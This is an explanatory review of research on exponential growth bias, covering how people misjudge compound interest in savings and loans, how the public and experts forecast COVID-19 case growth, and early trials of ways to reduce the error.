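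These two results differ greatly in size, but Schonger and Sele's cases grow about 13-fold, while Keren's prices grow almost a thousandfold. The subjects and materials also differed, so growth alone may not explain the gap. In both experiments, the typical person underestimated the quantity even though its growth rule was clear.

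## Savings and debt: paid tests, surveys and household records

Banks and lenders usually state an interest rate, so questions about savings and debts have a correct answer. Researchers can also compare people's answers with their finances to see whether those who misjudge growth end up with less money.

People who ignore compounding underestimate how much their savings will grow, so saving looks less worthwhile to them than it is. They also underestimate the cost of debt. If they borrowed $1,000 at 20% a year and made no repayments, they would expect to owe $3,000 after ten years, but they would owe $6,192.

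### What a loan costs

Loans with monthly repayments are harder to judge. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays it in 12 monthly payments of $100. The payments add up to $1,200, so the interest is $200. The loan costs about 35% a year, though it is easy to divide $200 by $1,000 and conclude that it costs 20%. The borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Each payment reduces the debt, which averages about $570 over the year, and $200 is 35% of $570.

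Stango and Zinman's 2009 paper used a question from the 1977 and 1983 US Survey of Consumer Finances. Respondents estimated the interest rate on a debt repaid monthly over a year. According to Levy and Tasoff, 98% of them underestimated it.

Stango and Zinman used the size of each household's error to measure its bias. Households with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, held less of their portfolio in shares and had lower net worth. Their long-term debt was no different. They preferred shorter loans, used financial advice more and benefited more from it. These patterns remained after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics.

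It is less clear that the loan question measures exponential growth bias. The exact monthly rate, i, solves

1,000 = 100 × [1 − (1 + i)<sup>−12</sup>] / i

which gives 2.92% a month, or 35% over 12 months. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula can produce an underestimate here. Someone who replaces the 12 in the exponent with 11, an exponent share (β) of 0.92, gets about 19.5% a year. But any β below 0.83 gives no positive interest rate at all, and the typical β in laboratory experiments was about 0.2.

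Levy and Tasoff's formula predicts an error in the other direction. Someone who ignores compounding but keeps track of every payment would put the monthly rate at 3.7%. Levy and Tasoff acknowledge that their model implies too high a monthly rate, and suggest that the person may still underestimate the yearly rate. But in this example, 12 months at 3.7% comes to 44%, which is also too high.

A simpler explanation is that many people divide $200 by $1,000 and forget that the debt shrinks. Someone who understands compounding could still make this mistake about loans. Levy and Tasoff also object that the survey relied on a single question with no reward for accuracy, that the question required several steps of arithmetic, and that people could answer it from their general sense of what loans cost.

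### Why the bias could lower or raise saving

Levy and Tasoff worked out how a person with the bias would spend and save over a lifetime. Part of the effect on spending comes from overvaluing future income. At an interest rate of 5%, $10,000 that arrives in 20 years is worth $3,769 today. Someone who ignores compounding values it at $5,000, feels richer than they are and spends more now.

The bias also makes each dollar saved seem to buy less future spending than it will, which can lower or raise saving. Some people will save less because the return looks poor. Others will save too much because they are determined to reach a target. For example, a person needs to set aside $14,205 today to have $100,000 in 40 years at 5%, but someone who ignores compounding would calculate $33,333. In theory, the bias lowers saving when people readily shift spending from one period to another, and it can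 raise saving when they do not and most of their income comes early in life.

The error also shrinks as retirement approaches, because less compounding remains. Savers find they have more than they expected and spend more, while borrowers find they owe more than they expected and cut back. A binding savings plan could therefore do harm by locking in the decisions people make early, when the error is largest.

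### A paid test of the American public

To measure the bias directly, Levy and Tasoff invited 990 members of a US survey panel to answer ten questions online, and 569 took part. They had a week to finish. A typical question described an asset that starts at $100 and grows 10% per period, and asked how much a second asset, which does not grow, would have to be worth to match it after 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, while someone who assumes straight-line growth would say $300. Levy and Tasoff paid $5 for finishing, plus 80 cents for each answer within 10% of the correct one and less for answers further off.

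About a third of Levy and Tasoff's participants ignored compounding entirely. The paper's introduction gives the median accuracy parameter (a) as 0.6, but its results section gives a median of 0.53 and a mean of 0.60. These two figures are probably swapped in the results section, since *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias* (Goda, Levy and colleagues, 2018), a later study that Levy and Tasoff both worked on, puts the median at 0.60 and the mean at 0.53.

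Participants repeated their errors fairly consistently. Of the 126 who ignored compounding in the first ten questions, 78 did so again in a second set. Few participants simplified the problems. One question compared saving for ten periods with saving for nine, so answering it required calculating only one period's interest, which about three-quarters of participants could do. Only 19% answered correctly, and 67% erred in the direction the bias predicts.

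The panel company had separate records of the savings and investments of 296 participants. Levy and Tasoff compared people of the same sex and state with similar income, age, education and household size. People who fully accounted for compounding had 55% more assets than people who ignored it entirely. The gap was 90% when they weighted the sample to match the US population. The difference was about $88,000 to $93,000, in a group whose average holding was $241,000.

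These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the 55% estimate runs from about 9% to 120%. The 296 people were also older and better educated than Americans in general, and 53% of them had a degree. Levy and Tasoff caution that the comparison does not establish cause.

They also simulated what the bias would cost, assuming that people act on their misjudgments in the way the model describes. A person who earns the median US income from 20 to 65, lives to 78 and ignores compounding would need a raise of between 2.8% and 5.2% to make up for the resulting mistakes.

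### Regular saving

Most pensions grow through regular contributions. Levy and Tasoff asked some questions about such saving, and a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the contributions, which is the answer a person would get by ignoring interest.

In 2011 the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Michael Liersch asked undergraduates how much regular saving at 5% interest would produce. According to *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019), the students' estimates fell further below the correct amount as the saving period lengthened, and at 40 years they were about a third of it. McGowan, Lunn and Robertson ran four experiments of their own in Ireland to compare regular saving with a single deposit.

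In one, 77 members of the public who had volunteered for a television programme on personal finance answered questions about an investment that earned 5% a year. For a single deposit of €1,000, the median answer at 20 years was 84% of the correct €2,653, and so a little above the straight-line answer of €2,000. People did much worse when the €1,000 went in every year:

| Years | Total paid in | Straight-line answer | Correct value | Median answer (approx.) |
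|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €20,000 | €30,500 | €34,719 | €21,000 |
| 30 | €30,000 | €53,250 | €69,761 | €31,000 |
| 40 | €40,000 | €81,000 | €126,840 | €43,000 |

The median answer is barely more than the total paid in. At 40 years, a quarter of the answers were below about €24,000, which would mean losing money on an investment that never falls. Ignoring compounding can't explain this, and McGowan and colleagues concluded that people also fail to add up contributions over long periods. Everyone answered the single-deposit question first, and the sums in the other question were much larger, which weakens the comparison.

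In another experiment, 39 people at an economics and psychology conference, almost all of them academic researchers, answered similar questions with 30 seconds for each and no calculators. As a group, they did not guess low. Their median answers for 30 years were €4,500 for the single deposit (correct value €4,322) and €75,000 for regular saving (correct value €69,761). Few of them were accurate, however, and the middle half of the answers on the single deposit ranged from 58% of the correct value to almost four times it.

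McGowan and colleagues gave 96 Dublin residents a more realistic task, comparing two savers. In the worked example, one saves €225 a month from age 35 and the other starts at 45. Participants had to say how much the later saver must put in each month to have the same amount at 65. Without interest, the answer would be €337.50, because the later saver has 20 years instead of 30. At 7% a year, one of the two rates in the experiment, it is about €520.

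The median answer left the later saver with 82% of the earlier saver's fund, or 90% when both savers made a single deposit. Other participants saw the later saver's contributions and had to say at what age that person could start. They did better, with medians of 89% for regular saving and 95% for single deposits. McGowan and colleagues suspect that people stayed too close to the number they saw first. Staying close to €225 means saving too little, whereas staying close to age 35 means starting early enough.

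Their idea that people fail to add up contributions also predicts larger errors near retirement. Ignoring interest, someone who starts at 35 instead of 25 must save a third more each month to reach the same total, while someone who starts at 55 instead of 45 must save twice as much. As predicted, people underestimated regular saving more, relative to single deposits, when retirement was closer.

In the last experiment, 180 Dublin residents chose which saver in each of 18 pairs would have more money at 65. The saver who started later always paid in more each month. Participants were right 81% of the time when the later starter would have more, but 70% of the time when the earlier starter would. Two-thirds of participants had first practised with a pension calculator, which if anything should have reduced the bias.

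### Retirement savings in a larger sample

Goda and colleagues tested whether the bias predicts retirement savings in 2,315 American adults, about eight times as many people as in Levy and Tasoff's comparison of assets. Participants could earn up to $3 on each of five questions about growth. About 32% ignored compounding, 39% underestimated it, 20% were accurate and 9% overestimated it. The accurate share is larger than in Levy and Tasoff's study partly because Goda and colleagues accepted a wider range of values as accurate.

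They also measured present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, by asking people to choose between money today and more money in a year. Present bias is a competing explanation for low savings, but its correlation with misjudging growth was only −0.04.

Goda and colleagues compared people who were similar in income, education, attitude to risk, cognitive ability and financial knowledge, among other things. At 65, those with fully accurate perceptions of compounding had about $40,000 more in retirement savings than those who ignored it. The difference is about a fifth of the average retirement savings of people in their sixties. Saving about $26 more a month from age 25, at a 5% return, would make up most of it.

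The link between exponential growth bias and household finances is narrower than Levy and Tasoff's results suggest. The bias predicted how much people had saved for retirement, but not whether they had saved anything. It did not predict their other savings, mortgages, other debts or net worth. It significantly predicted retirement savings only among people with above-median incomes, perhaps because people with little to spare save little however well they understand interest.

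The proportional gap was also much smaller. When Goda and colleagues analysed the logarithm of retirement savings, which measures differences in percentage terms, fully accurate people had about 12% more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Levy and Tasoff had found 55% to 90% with a similar method, but they counted all investments, not only retirement savings.

The results for payday loans, which are small, expensive and short-term, were also weak. About 8% of people had taken one in the previous five years, and the rate was 2.5 percentage points higher among people who ignored compounding, a difference significant only at the 10% level. How much compounding matters for such a loan depends on how long it lasts. Levy and Tasoff give the example of a borrower who pays $125 to settle a $100 loan after a month. The cost is $25 whatever the borrower thinks about compounding.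 If the lender instead kept adding 25% a month for a year, the debt would reach $1,455, while someone who ignored compounding would expect $400.

### Who makes the error

A person's background is a weak predictor of how badly they will misjudge growth. Levy and Tasoff found no relation between a and education, age, race or sex. Goda and colleagues, with a larger sample, found somewhat higher accuracy among people with more education and higher scores on a short test of cognitive ability, and lower accuracy among women. All their background measures together explained only about 8% of the variation in a.

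General financial knowledge didn't help predict accuracy in Levy and Tasoff's sample. They measured it with a standard three-question quiz that has no question specifically about compounding. They mention an earlier study by Johan Almenberg and Christer Gerdes in which people who scored better on a different measure of financial knowledge were less biased. In the Dublin experiments, people with degrees did better on some tasks but not on others.

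Mathematical training reduces the error when people can apply it. The business students in Cordes and colleagues' experiment had studied compound interest in their first year. Without a calculator, their median answer was still 54% too low when they projected a value forward and 41% too high when they worked backwards from a future value. With a calculator, 89% of their answers to the simplest questions were within 10% of the truth. In Levy and Tasoff's study, the 6% of people who reported using an online calculator had a median a of 0.96, compared with 0.56 for everyone else. People who choose to use one may already understand more, so the calculator may not explain the difference.

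### Who knows that they make it

Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, reported that people in a laboratory experiment overrated their ability to judge exponential growth. People who trust their own answers have no reason to use a calculator or ask for advice, as they could if they knew they were bad at these calculations.

*The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings* (Goda, Levy and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the retirement study, found the same in the wider population. After the five paid questions, participants chose between a fixed sum and whatever their answers had earned. The smallest fixed sum a person would accept showed how much they thought their answers were worth. On average, people overvalued their answers by 31% of the maximum payment, or about $4.60 for someone who could earn $15. The true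 figure is probably higher, because people who dislike risk will accept a low fixed sum even when they are confident.

It is unclear whether overconfidence makes people poorer. In the 2015 version of their paper, Goda and colleagues found that overconfident people had lower retirement savings, even after accounting for exponential growth bias itself. In the 2018 version, they no longer found a significant relationship.

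Cordes and colleagues asked 76 students how likely each of their answers was to be within 10% of the truth. The students' average estimate was 37%, but only 8% of the answers were that close. For each question, they also named the most they would pay to be judged on an answer worked out with a calculator. The researchers compared these bids with how much the calculator actually raised the students' earnings:

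| Type of question | Average bid | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Future or present value of one sum | €8.27 | €8.23 |
| Difference between two growing sums | €8.62 | €8.00 |
| Growing sum adjusted for another rate, such as fees | €8.78 | €7.49 |
| Series of regular contributions | €8.65 | €1.62 |

Cordes and colleagues expected overconfident students to bid too little for a calculator, but on average the students bid too much. They bid about the same for every type of question, even though the calculator hardly helped with regular contributions, a kind of calculation pension savers also face. Most students did not know which formula to use for these questions. With a calculator, they thought their answers had a 59% chance of being close, but only 10% were.

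The students knew they needed help, but not what kind. The experiment may overstate how often people look for help in ordinary life, because it offered a calculator after every question and made the students think about their errors. Levy and Tasoff's participants could use any tool, and most still underestimated growth.

### Whether the bias causes lower savings

These surveys record the bias and people's finances at about the same time, so something else, such as ability or education, could explain why the two go together. When Goda and colleagues allowed only for characteristics such as age, sex, family and attitude to risk, people who judged compounding with full accuracy had $77,000 more retirement savings at 65 than people who ignored it. The gap fell to $48,000 when they also allowed for education, income and retirement status, and to $40,000 when they added cognitive ability and financial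 knowledge. These adjustments may remove too much of the gap, because Goda and colleagues expected the bias to affect some of the added characteristics too.

General financial knowledge seems a weaker explanation than income or education, since adding both it and cognitive ability reduced the gap by only $7,000. Stango and Zinman also found little evidence that their measure of the bias merely reflected general financial sophistication, though their survey question has the problems already described.

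Measurement error is harder to rule out. When the same people answered Goda and colleagues' growth questions twice, the correlation between their scores was only 0.21. Random error of this kind usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. In the 2015 version, the researchers estimated that removing both exponential growth bias and present bias would raise retirement savings by 12%, or by as much as 70% after correcting for measurement error. Both figures assume that the biases cause the lower savings.

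If the short cognitive test missed much of people's ability, the growth questions might partly measure the ability it missed and so appear more important than they are. Goda and colleagues checked this with 1,287 people who had also taken a 45-question test. Replacing the short test with the long one changed the estimated gap from $57,000 to $60,000. A longer financial quiz also made little difference, but only 706 people had taken it, and in that group the gap was not statistically significant with either quiz.

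Causation could also run the other way, if people with savings learn from their statements how interest builds up. Goda and colleagues argue that people with high incomes, who have more opportunity to save, should then be more accurate, but they found almost no relation between income and a. Levy and Tasoff's finding that older people are no more accurate is also evidence against this explanation. Neither result rules it out, because people can earn a lot or grow old without ever following an investment closely.

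The most puzzling finding is that the bias did not predict how much people contributed to their employers' retirement plans. If people save less because returns look small, the most natural result would be lower contributions. Goda and colleagues also found no significant difference in how people divided their retirement savings between shares and other investments. They had contribution figures for only about half of the sample, so they may have missed a modest effect, but without an effect on contributions it is unclear how the bias would lead to smaller retirement funds.

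The economist Karna Basu argues, with supporting survey data, that the bias leads risk-tolerant people to choose investments that are too safe and risk-averse people to choose investments that are too risky. Ensthaler and colleagues' asset, which repeatedly gained 70% or lost 60%, suggests how this could happen. Someone who ignored compounding would underestimate its average outcome, which matters most to risk-takers, and greatly overestimate its typical outcome, which matters more to cautious people. If Basu is right, the two errors could cancel out in an average across all investors, and Goda and colleagues' result for shares would not show that the bias has no effect on investment.

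Preferences can also distort measurements of the bias. In *Individual preferences and the exponential growth bias*, Königsheim, Lukas and Nöth (2018) used people's choices between payments to estimate the bias together with their patience and how much they valued additional money. The estimated bias was about half as large as when the researchers assumed that every additional euro is worth the same to a person. This problem affects studies that infer the bias from choices more than it affects Levy and Tasoff's questions, which have an arithmetical answer whatever a person's preferences.

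Researchers cannot randomly assign the bias, but they can randomly choose whose bias they try to correct. In 2015 Goda and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive information meant to offset the two biases, and the more biased people changed their savings choices more. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but the choices were hypothetical. There is especially little evidence on debt. Han and Yin (2023) noted in *Interest Rate Misperception in the Credit Card Market* that few studies had tested whether beliefs about the cost of debt affect how much people borrow.

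The bias may also cost borrowers money by leading lenders to charge them higher rates. Stango and Zinman later found that the gap in interest rates between the most and least biased borrowers was smaller where the authorities enforced laws requiring lenders to disclose rates. This suggests that lenders charge biased borrowers more when they can. Most of the correlations between the bias and household wealth could reflect either these higher rates or borrowers' own mistakes about how much to save or borrow.

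## COVID-19: how people projected case numbers

In early 2020, people had to use case counts in the news to judge how fast the coronavirus would spread, because its growth rate, unlike a bank's interest rate, was not stated in advance. At first, those counts grew exponentially. In the United States, confirmed cases rose from 2,183 on March 13 to 96,968 two weeks later. Researchers who ran surveys at the time could check people's estimates against the official figures within days.

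### Estimating the recent past

Lammers and colleagues asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to estimate the case counts for March 17 to 21. Participants understated the growth over those five days by 45.7%. Their average estimates rose almost in a straight line, starting too high and ending too low. The question was about days that had already passed, so an expected future slowdown in the epidemic cannot explain the error.

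The straightness of the line is weaker evidence than it seems, because an exponential curve bends little over five days. If cases double every three days, a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation over that period. The estimates mainly erred by rising too slowly. Someone who knew the figure for March 17 and added the same number each day would have been right on the first day, but the participants' average was wrong on both the first and last days. Perhaps many of them remembered one figure from the news, were unsure which day it belonged to, and gave similar numbers for the whole week. That would flatten the average even if they understood compounding.

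Conservatives understated the growth more than liberals did, although they gave higher numbers for the first three days. Lammers and colleagues connect this difference with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus. Teichman and Zamir suggest motivated reasoning, in which people judge a claim more favourably when they want it to be true. A difference in how the two groups calculated compound growth is unlikely to explain why they disagreed about a published number.

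### Forecasting from real counts

In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (2022), University of Michigan psychologists Fansher, Adkins and colleagues describe two rounds of forecasts. In late March 2020, participants saw five weekly US case counts (68, 319, 2,183, 19,367 and 96,968) and predicted the totals 3, 6 and 9 days after the last count. On April 7, a second group, about half of whom had taken part in the first round, did the same with newer counts. The last two were 215,003 on April 1 and 393,782 on April 7.

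The table compares the mean forecasts with the actual counts and with two mechanical projections. Both projections use only the last two counts that participants saw. One repeats the average daily increase between those counts, and the other continues the average daily growth rate.

| Date forecast | Same daily increase | Mean forecast | Actual count | Same growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 30 | 130,000 | 141,000 | 166,000 | 193,000 |
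| April 2 | 163,000 | 207,000 | 248,000 | 386,000 |
| April 5 | 197,000 | 270,000 | 341,000 | 769,000 |
| April 10 | 483,000 | 476,000 | 506,000 | 533,000 |
| April 13 | 573,000 | 602,000 | 591,000 | 721,000 |
| April 16 | 662,000 | 752,000 | 678,000 | 976,000 |

In the March round, about four in five people guessed too low for each date. In the April round, the mean forecast for the last date was 11% too high. But people seem to have made their forecasts in much the same way both times. With one small exception, the mean forecast fell between a straight-line projection and an exponential one. By mid-April, however, the count was rising by a nearly constant amount each day, so people who allowed for some compounding guessed too high, whereas in March they had guessed too low.

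Greater public knowledge of the virus could also explain the change. To test this, Fansher and colleagues later showed both sets of counts to new participants as data from a hypothetical country. The nine-day forecasts were again too low for the March counts and too high for the April counts, so the shape of the data is the better explanation.

These averages exclude 400 of the 1,198 participants in the March round because they gave impossible forecasts, mostly totals below the number of cases already confirmed. The researchers also dropped forecasts more than ten times the last count. A third of the sample had apparently misunderstood what a running total was, a more basic problem than misjudging its growth.

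Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, used a similar task with 334 people in 43 countries and paid extra for predictions within 5% of the actual count. Each participant saw three weekly counts from each of two real countries and predicted the next two weeks. The data came from Germany, France, Spain and the United States, but the researchers hid the countries' names and never showed people their own country, so that local news could not influence the answers.

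In the later phase of these outbreaks, the actual counts averaged 17,450 in the fourth week and 55,934 in the fifth, while the median predictions were 9,500 and 18,000. On a logarithmic scale, the median participant missed 42% of the growth to the fourth week and 46% of the growth to the fifth. Predictions curved upwards but were closer to a straight line than to the real counts.

Participants in countries with at least 1,000 confirmed cases were more biased than those in countries with fewer than 100, and people with degrees were more biased than people without. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people in badly affected countries had grown tired of the subject, but did not measure fatigue directly.

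### Allowing for a slowdown

One objection to these studies is that real epidemics slow down, so a forecast below the exponential may be good judgment. Fansher and colleagues mention this possibility, since many exponential trends turn out to be the first part of an S-shaped curve. The objection is clearly right over long horizons. US cases doubled about every three days in the week before March 27. At that rate, cases would have exceeded the country's population of about 330 million by early May.

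The table shows that, over much shorter periods too, people who understated compounding were more accurate than a projection that held the growth rate constant. Three days ahead, continuing the March growth rate gives a figure about 16% too high, while the mean forecast was 15% too low. Nine days ahead, the exponential projection is more than twice the actual count, while the mean forecast was 21% too low.

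A fairer test is to compare forecasts with the actual counts, which already include any slowdown. The March forecasts in the Michigan study were still too low by this standard, and so were the median predictions that Banerjee and colleagues collected for the later outbreaks. But a forecaster can reason well and still be wrong about a single epidemic, and confirmed cases depend on how many people get tested as well as how many are ill.

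The April forecasts make it less likely that people were deliberately allowing for a slowdown. In the counts participants saw, the doubling time had lengthened from about four days in the last week of March to nearly seven days in early April. Someone who knew that epidemics level off had good reason to expect a further slowdown, yet the mean forecasts for April 13 and 16 were too high. People may have chosen a number between a straight-line projection and continued growth at the recent rate, whatever stage the epidemic had reached.

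The objection also cannot explain errors about the past, or errors on questions that specify a fixed growth rate. Schonger and Sele asked some participants about a disease whose cases grew by 26% a day for 30 days. The correct answer was 999,253 cases, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90% of answers were too low. A straight-line projection would have given about 8,600.

### Misjudged compounding or an uncertain virus

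Low forecasts in 2020 could have come from misjudging compounding, from uncertainty about how the virus and the restrictions would develop, or from both. Schonger and Sele removed the second source by stating a constant growth rate in their question. The error was still large, so misjudged compounding alone can produce serious underestimates of an epidemic.

The exponent share (β) from Wagenaar and Sagaria's model allows a rough comparison between Schonger and Sele's results and forecasts from real data. If α is 1, Schonger and Sele's median participant accounted for 39% of the true exponent. In the Michigan study, the mean forecast for April 5 corresponds to 49% of the exponent implied by the previous week's growth. If people had lowered their forecasts further because they expected restrictions to work, the share should have been smaller with real data, but it was larger.

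This comparison is crude because it sets a median against a mean, which a few high forecasts can raise, and because the horizons (30 days and 9 days) and the participants differed. A better experiment would give the same people both a fixed growth rate and a real series, and ask them what slowdown they expected. Without one, researchers can say that misjudged compounding could account for most of the error in short forecasts, but not how much it actually caused.

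Strictly linear projection explains less of these results, because the typical answer in all three forecasting studies lay above the straight line, as did the savings estimates of many of Levy and Tasoff's participants.

### Whether the bias changed behaviour

If people underestimate an epidemic, they may take fewer precautions. Fansher and colleagues asked participants how successfully they had isolated themselves, how successfully they would do so the following week, and how long social distancing would have to last. They compared the answers with the forecasts using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

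People who forecast more cases expected distancing to last longer, with correlations of 0.15 in March and 0.10 in April. Forecasts were more weakly correlated with isolation itself, at 0.09 for past isolation and 0.06 for planned isolation in March, and about zero for both in April. Many states issued stay-at-home orders between the two rounds, which may have left less room for personal judgment. But even in March, forecasts could explain very little of the difference between people who isolated and people who did not.

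Banerjee and colleagues found a more consistent relationship. Participants with a larger bias reported following safety advice less in the previous week, particularly advice to stay at home, minimize contact and avoid gatherings. They were also more tolerant of other people breaking the rules and more satisfied with their government's response. However, they reported wearing masks more, which the researchers suggest is because they went out more and so needed masks more often.

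Neither study can show that the bias made people less careful. Both relied on self-reports and measured forecasts and precautions at the same time. A worried person might follow the case numbers closely and also stay at home, and a careless survey respondent might give poor forecasts and random answers about precautions. Banerjee and colleagues adjusted for age, education, health and income, among other things, but this does not account for worry or carelessness. They say they did not design the study to support causal claims about compliance.

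Random assignment deals with that problem. In two further experiments, Lammers and colleagues found that correcting the misperception increased support for social distancing. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) reports a similar effect in Germany. These experiments measured attitudes, though, and people can approve of a rule without following it. By February 2022, Berg and colleagues had found only about a dozen studies of exponential growth bias in infectious disease.

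### Experts and the public

Experts in epidemics should be harder to mislead, because they know how infections spread and which data to trust. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, tested this with 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public. The experts, recruited through social media, were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and a virologist. Participants gave forecasts for the end of 2020, nearly all of them between April 7 and 12 of that year.

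| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 |

The outcomes for infections and death rates are later estimates, because nobody could count every infection. Experts were more accurate than the public on all four questions, and also more accurate than its most numerate quarter. That quarter's median prediction for infections was 800,000, closer than the 250,000 for the public as a whole but still an eighth of the outcome.

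Failure to compound growth does not seem to fully explain the public's answers. Their median estimate of infections was about 26 times too low, but their median estimate of the British death rate was more than three times too high, which misjudging growth cannot explain. A simpler explanation is that many people were thinking of confirmed cases, which were only a small part of all infections. Counting only confirmed cases makes the number of people infected seem much smaller, and the disease much deadlier, than it is. Recchia and colleagues suggest that experts did well on the death rates because they already knew of early estimates.

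A forecast for nearly nine months ahead also depends far more on lockdowns and later waves than on the growth rate in early April. The low death forecasts are evidence that people underestimated the pandemic, but only weak evidence of why they did.

The experts and the public were both overconfident. Recchia and colleagues asked for ranges with a 75% chance of containing the true figure, but depending on the question, the experts' ranges contained it 36% to 57% of the time and the public's 8% to 20%. Recchia and colleagues also describe a German survey from mid-March in which the median forecast of deaths for all of 2020 was out of date 16 days later. In *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from the same month, health workers made better predictions than other people but still underestimated the pandemic.

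Short forecasts are a better test of how experts handle exponential growth. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed American specialists in modelling infectious disease every week from mid-February to mid-May 2020. An average of about 19 experts per survey predicted the number of confirmed US cases by the coming Sunday. The median of their combined forecast was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys, and the average error in the other nine was 2.5%.

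The experts began receiving feedback on their earlier predictions on March 9, and their accuracy improved soon after. McAndrew and Reich mention the two together, but the data were also improving, which may have helped. In early March, estimates of total infections from both the experts and the computer models available then were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than other researchers' estimates a year later. An expert who misjudges how many people are already infected can forecast badly even if they judge compounding correctly.

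Even so, specialists could be badly wrong over two weeks. Recchia and colleagues examined the survey of March 16 and 17, in which 18 modellers also forecast the number of cases on March 29. The combined forecast put an 80% chance on a count between 10,500 and 81,500. The actual count was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 had thought possible.

The same group was much less wrong about the eventual scale of the epidemic. In mid-March, when the virus had killed fewer than 100 people in the United States, the combined forecast gave a 46% chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year. The COVID Tracking Project counted 336,802. These experts knew the epidemic could become enormous, but most did not expect it to grow so much within two weeks.

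Expert forecasts of epidemics are sometimes too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% were within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of seven "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarizes three comparisons of human forecasts with computer models, one on influenza and two on COVID-19. People tended to predict cases better than the models in all three, but they predicted deaths worse in the two on COVID-19.

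### What is known about officials

Teichman and Zamir argue that governments tend to respond too late to threats that grow exponentially. They suggest that officials may underestimate the growth themselves, or may understand it but hesitate to impose costly measures on voters who underestimate it.

There is little evidence that either happened in 2020. Teichman and Zamir write that it is "impossible to make strong causal claims" about the bias and policy, and every behavioural study they reviewed was about individual decisions. The only direct test of policymakers they mention is in a footnote about Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 paper, which included a sample of members of the Pennsylvania Joint Conservation Committee.

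The rest of their case consists of examples. President Trump repeatedly stressed how few cases there were in the early weeks. New York City's mayor put off closing schools until the city's head of disease control threatened to resign. The British government was inclined to wait until researchers at Imperial College London published a report on the likely course of the epidemic. All of these are consistent with exponential growth bias, but also with fear of economic damage or distrust of experts.

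Teichman and Zamir have better evidence that delay was harmful. They cite a simulation of New York City in which imposing social distancing a week earlier reduced the number of cases by the end of May from 203,261 to 41,366, while waiting another week increased it to about 1.4 million. The first difference is almost exactly the fivefold growth expected in a week when cases double every three days. The simulation shows why it would be dangerous for a government to underestimate growth, but not that any government did so. Teichman and Zamir also warn against treating every fast-growing phenomenon as a reason for drastic action.

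The UK's public inquiry, which published its findings on political decision-making in November 2025, gives the fullest official account of how a government made these decisions. *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes* (Ben Ireland, 2025) reports that the inquiry concluded the UK's governments "failed to appreciate the scale of the threat". The inquiry also found that locking down one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave.

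The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings support more than one explanation for the delay. According to its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, limited testing and poor surveillance meant that decision-makers did not realize how far the virus had spread. Someone who underestimates current cases will also underestimate next month's, even with perfect arithmetic. But according to the chair's statement on the *Module 2 Report*, ministers had received clear and compelling advice by mid-March that covered exponential growth and the likely loss of life.

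Such advice may not be enough to correct a person's intuition. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an experiment from 2020, 83% of the participants who saw a daily growth rate expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, yet participants then underestimated it themselves. Ministers, unlike these participants, had modellers who could do the calculation for them. Some ministers may have misjudged the growth anyway, while others may have accepted the projections but doubted that the public would tolerate a lockdown. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need weekly records of the case numbers that officials themselves expected.

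## Trials of ways to reduce the bias

Knowing about exponential growth bias does little to prevent it, so researchers have tried describing growth differently, breaking the calculation into steps, redrawing graphs and doing the arithmetic for people.

These remedies may help people answer questions about growth more accurately, change their attitudes, such as by increasing support for a lockdown, or change their behaviour, such as by getting them to pay more into a pension. Researchers often measure only one of these outcomes and hope that the others follow.

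### Doubling times and time gained

Schonger and Sele's epidemic experiment of March 2020 was a trial of different wordings. They gave each of 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, one of four versions of the same problem. In every version, a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease. Cases would grow by 26% a day, or by 9% a day if the country adopted measures such as social distancing. Some students read these growth rates, and others read that cases would double every 3 days or every 8 days, which describes the same two epidemics. Some had to estimate the number of cases after 30 days, and others the time until the country reached a million cases. The researchers asked everyone not to use a calculator. The median answers in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* were:

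| Question | Correct answer | Median with growth rates | Median with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast epidemic | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow epidemic | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the epidemic | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days until a million cases, fast epidemic | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days until a million cases, slow epidemic | 80 | 90 | 80 |
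| Days gained by slowing the epidemic | 50 | 60 | 50 |

For the fast epidemic, students' median estimate of cases was 17 times as high with doubling times as with growth rates, but still only a quarter of the correct number. The share who guessed too low fell from 90% to 67%.

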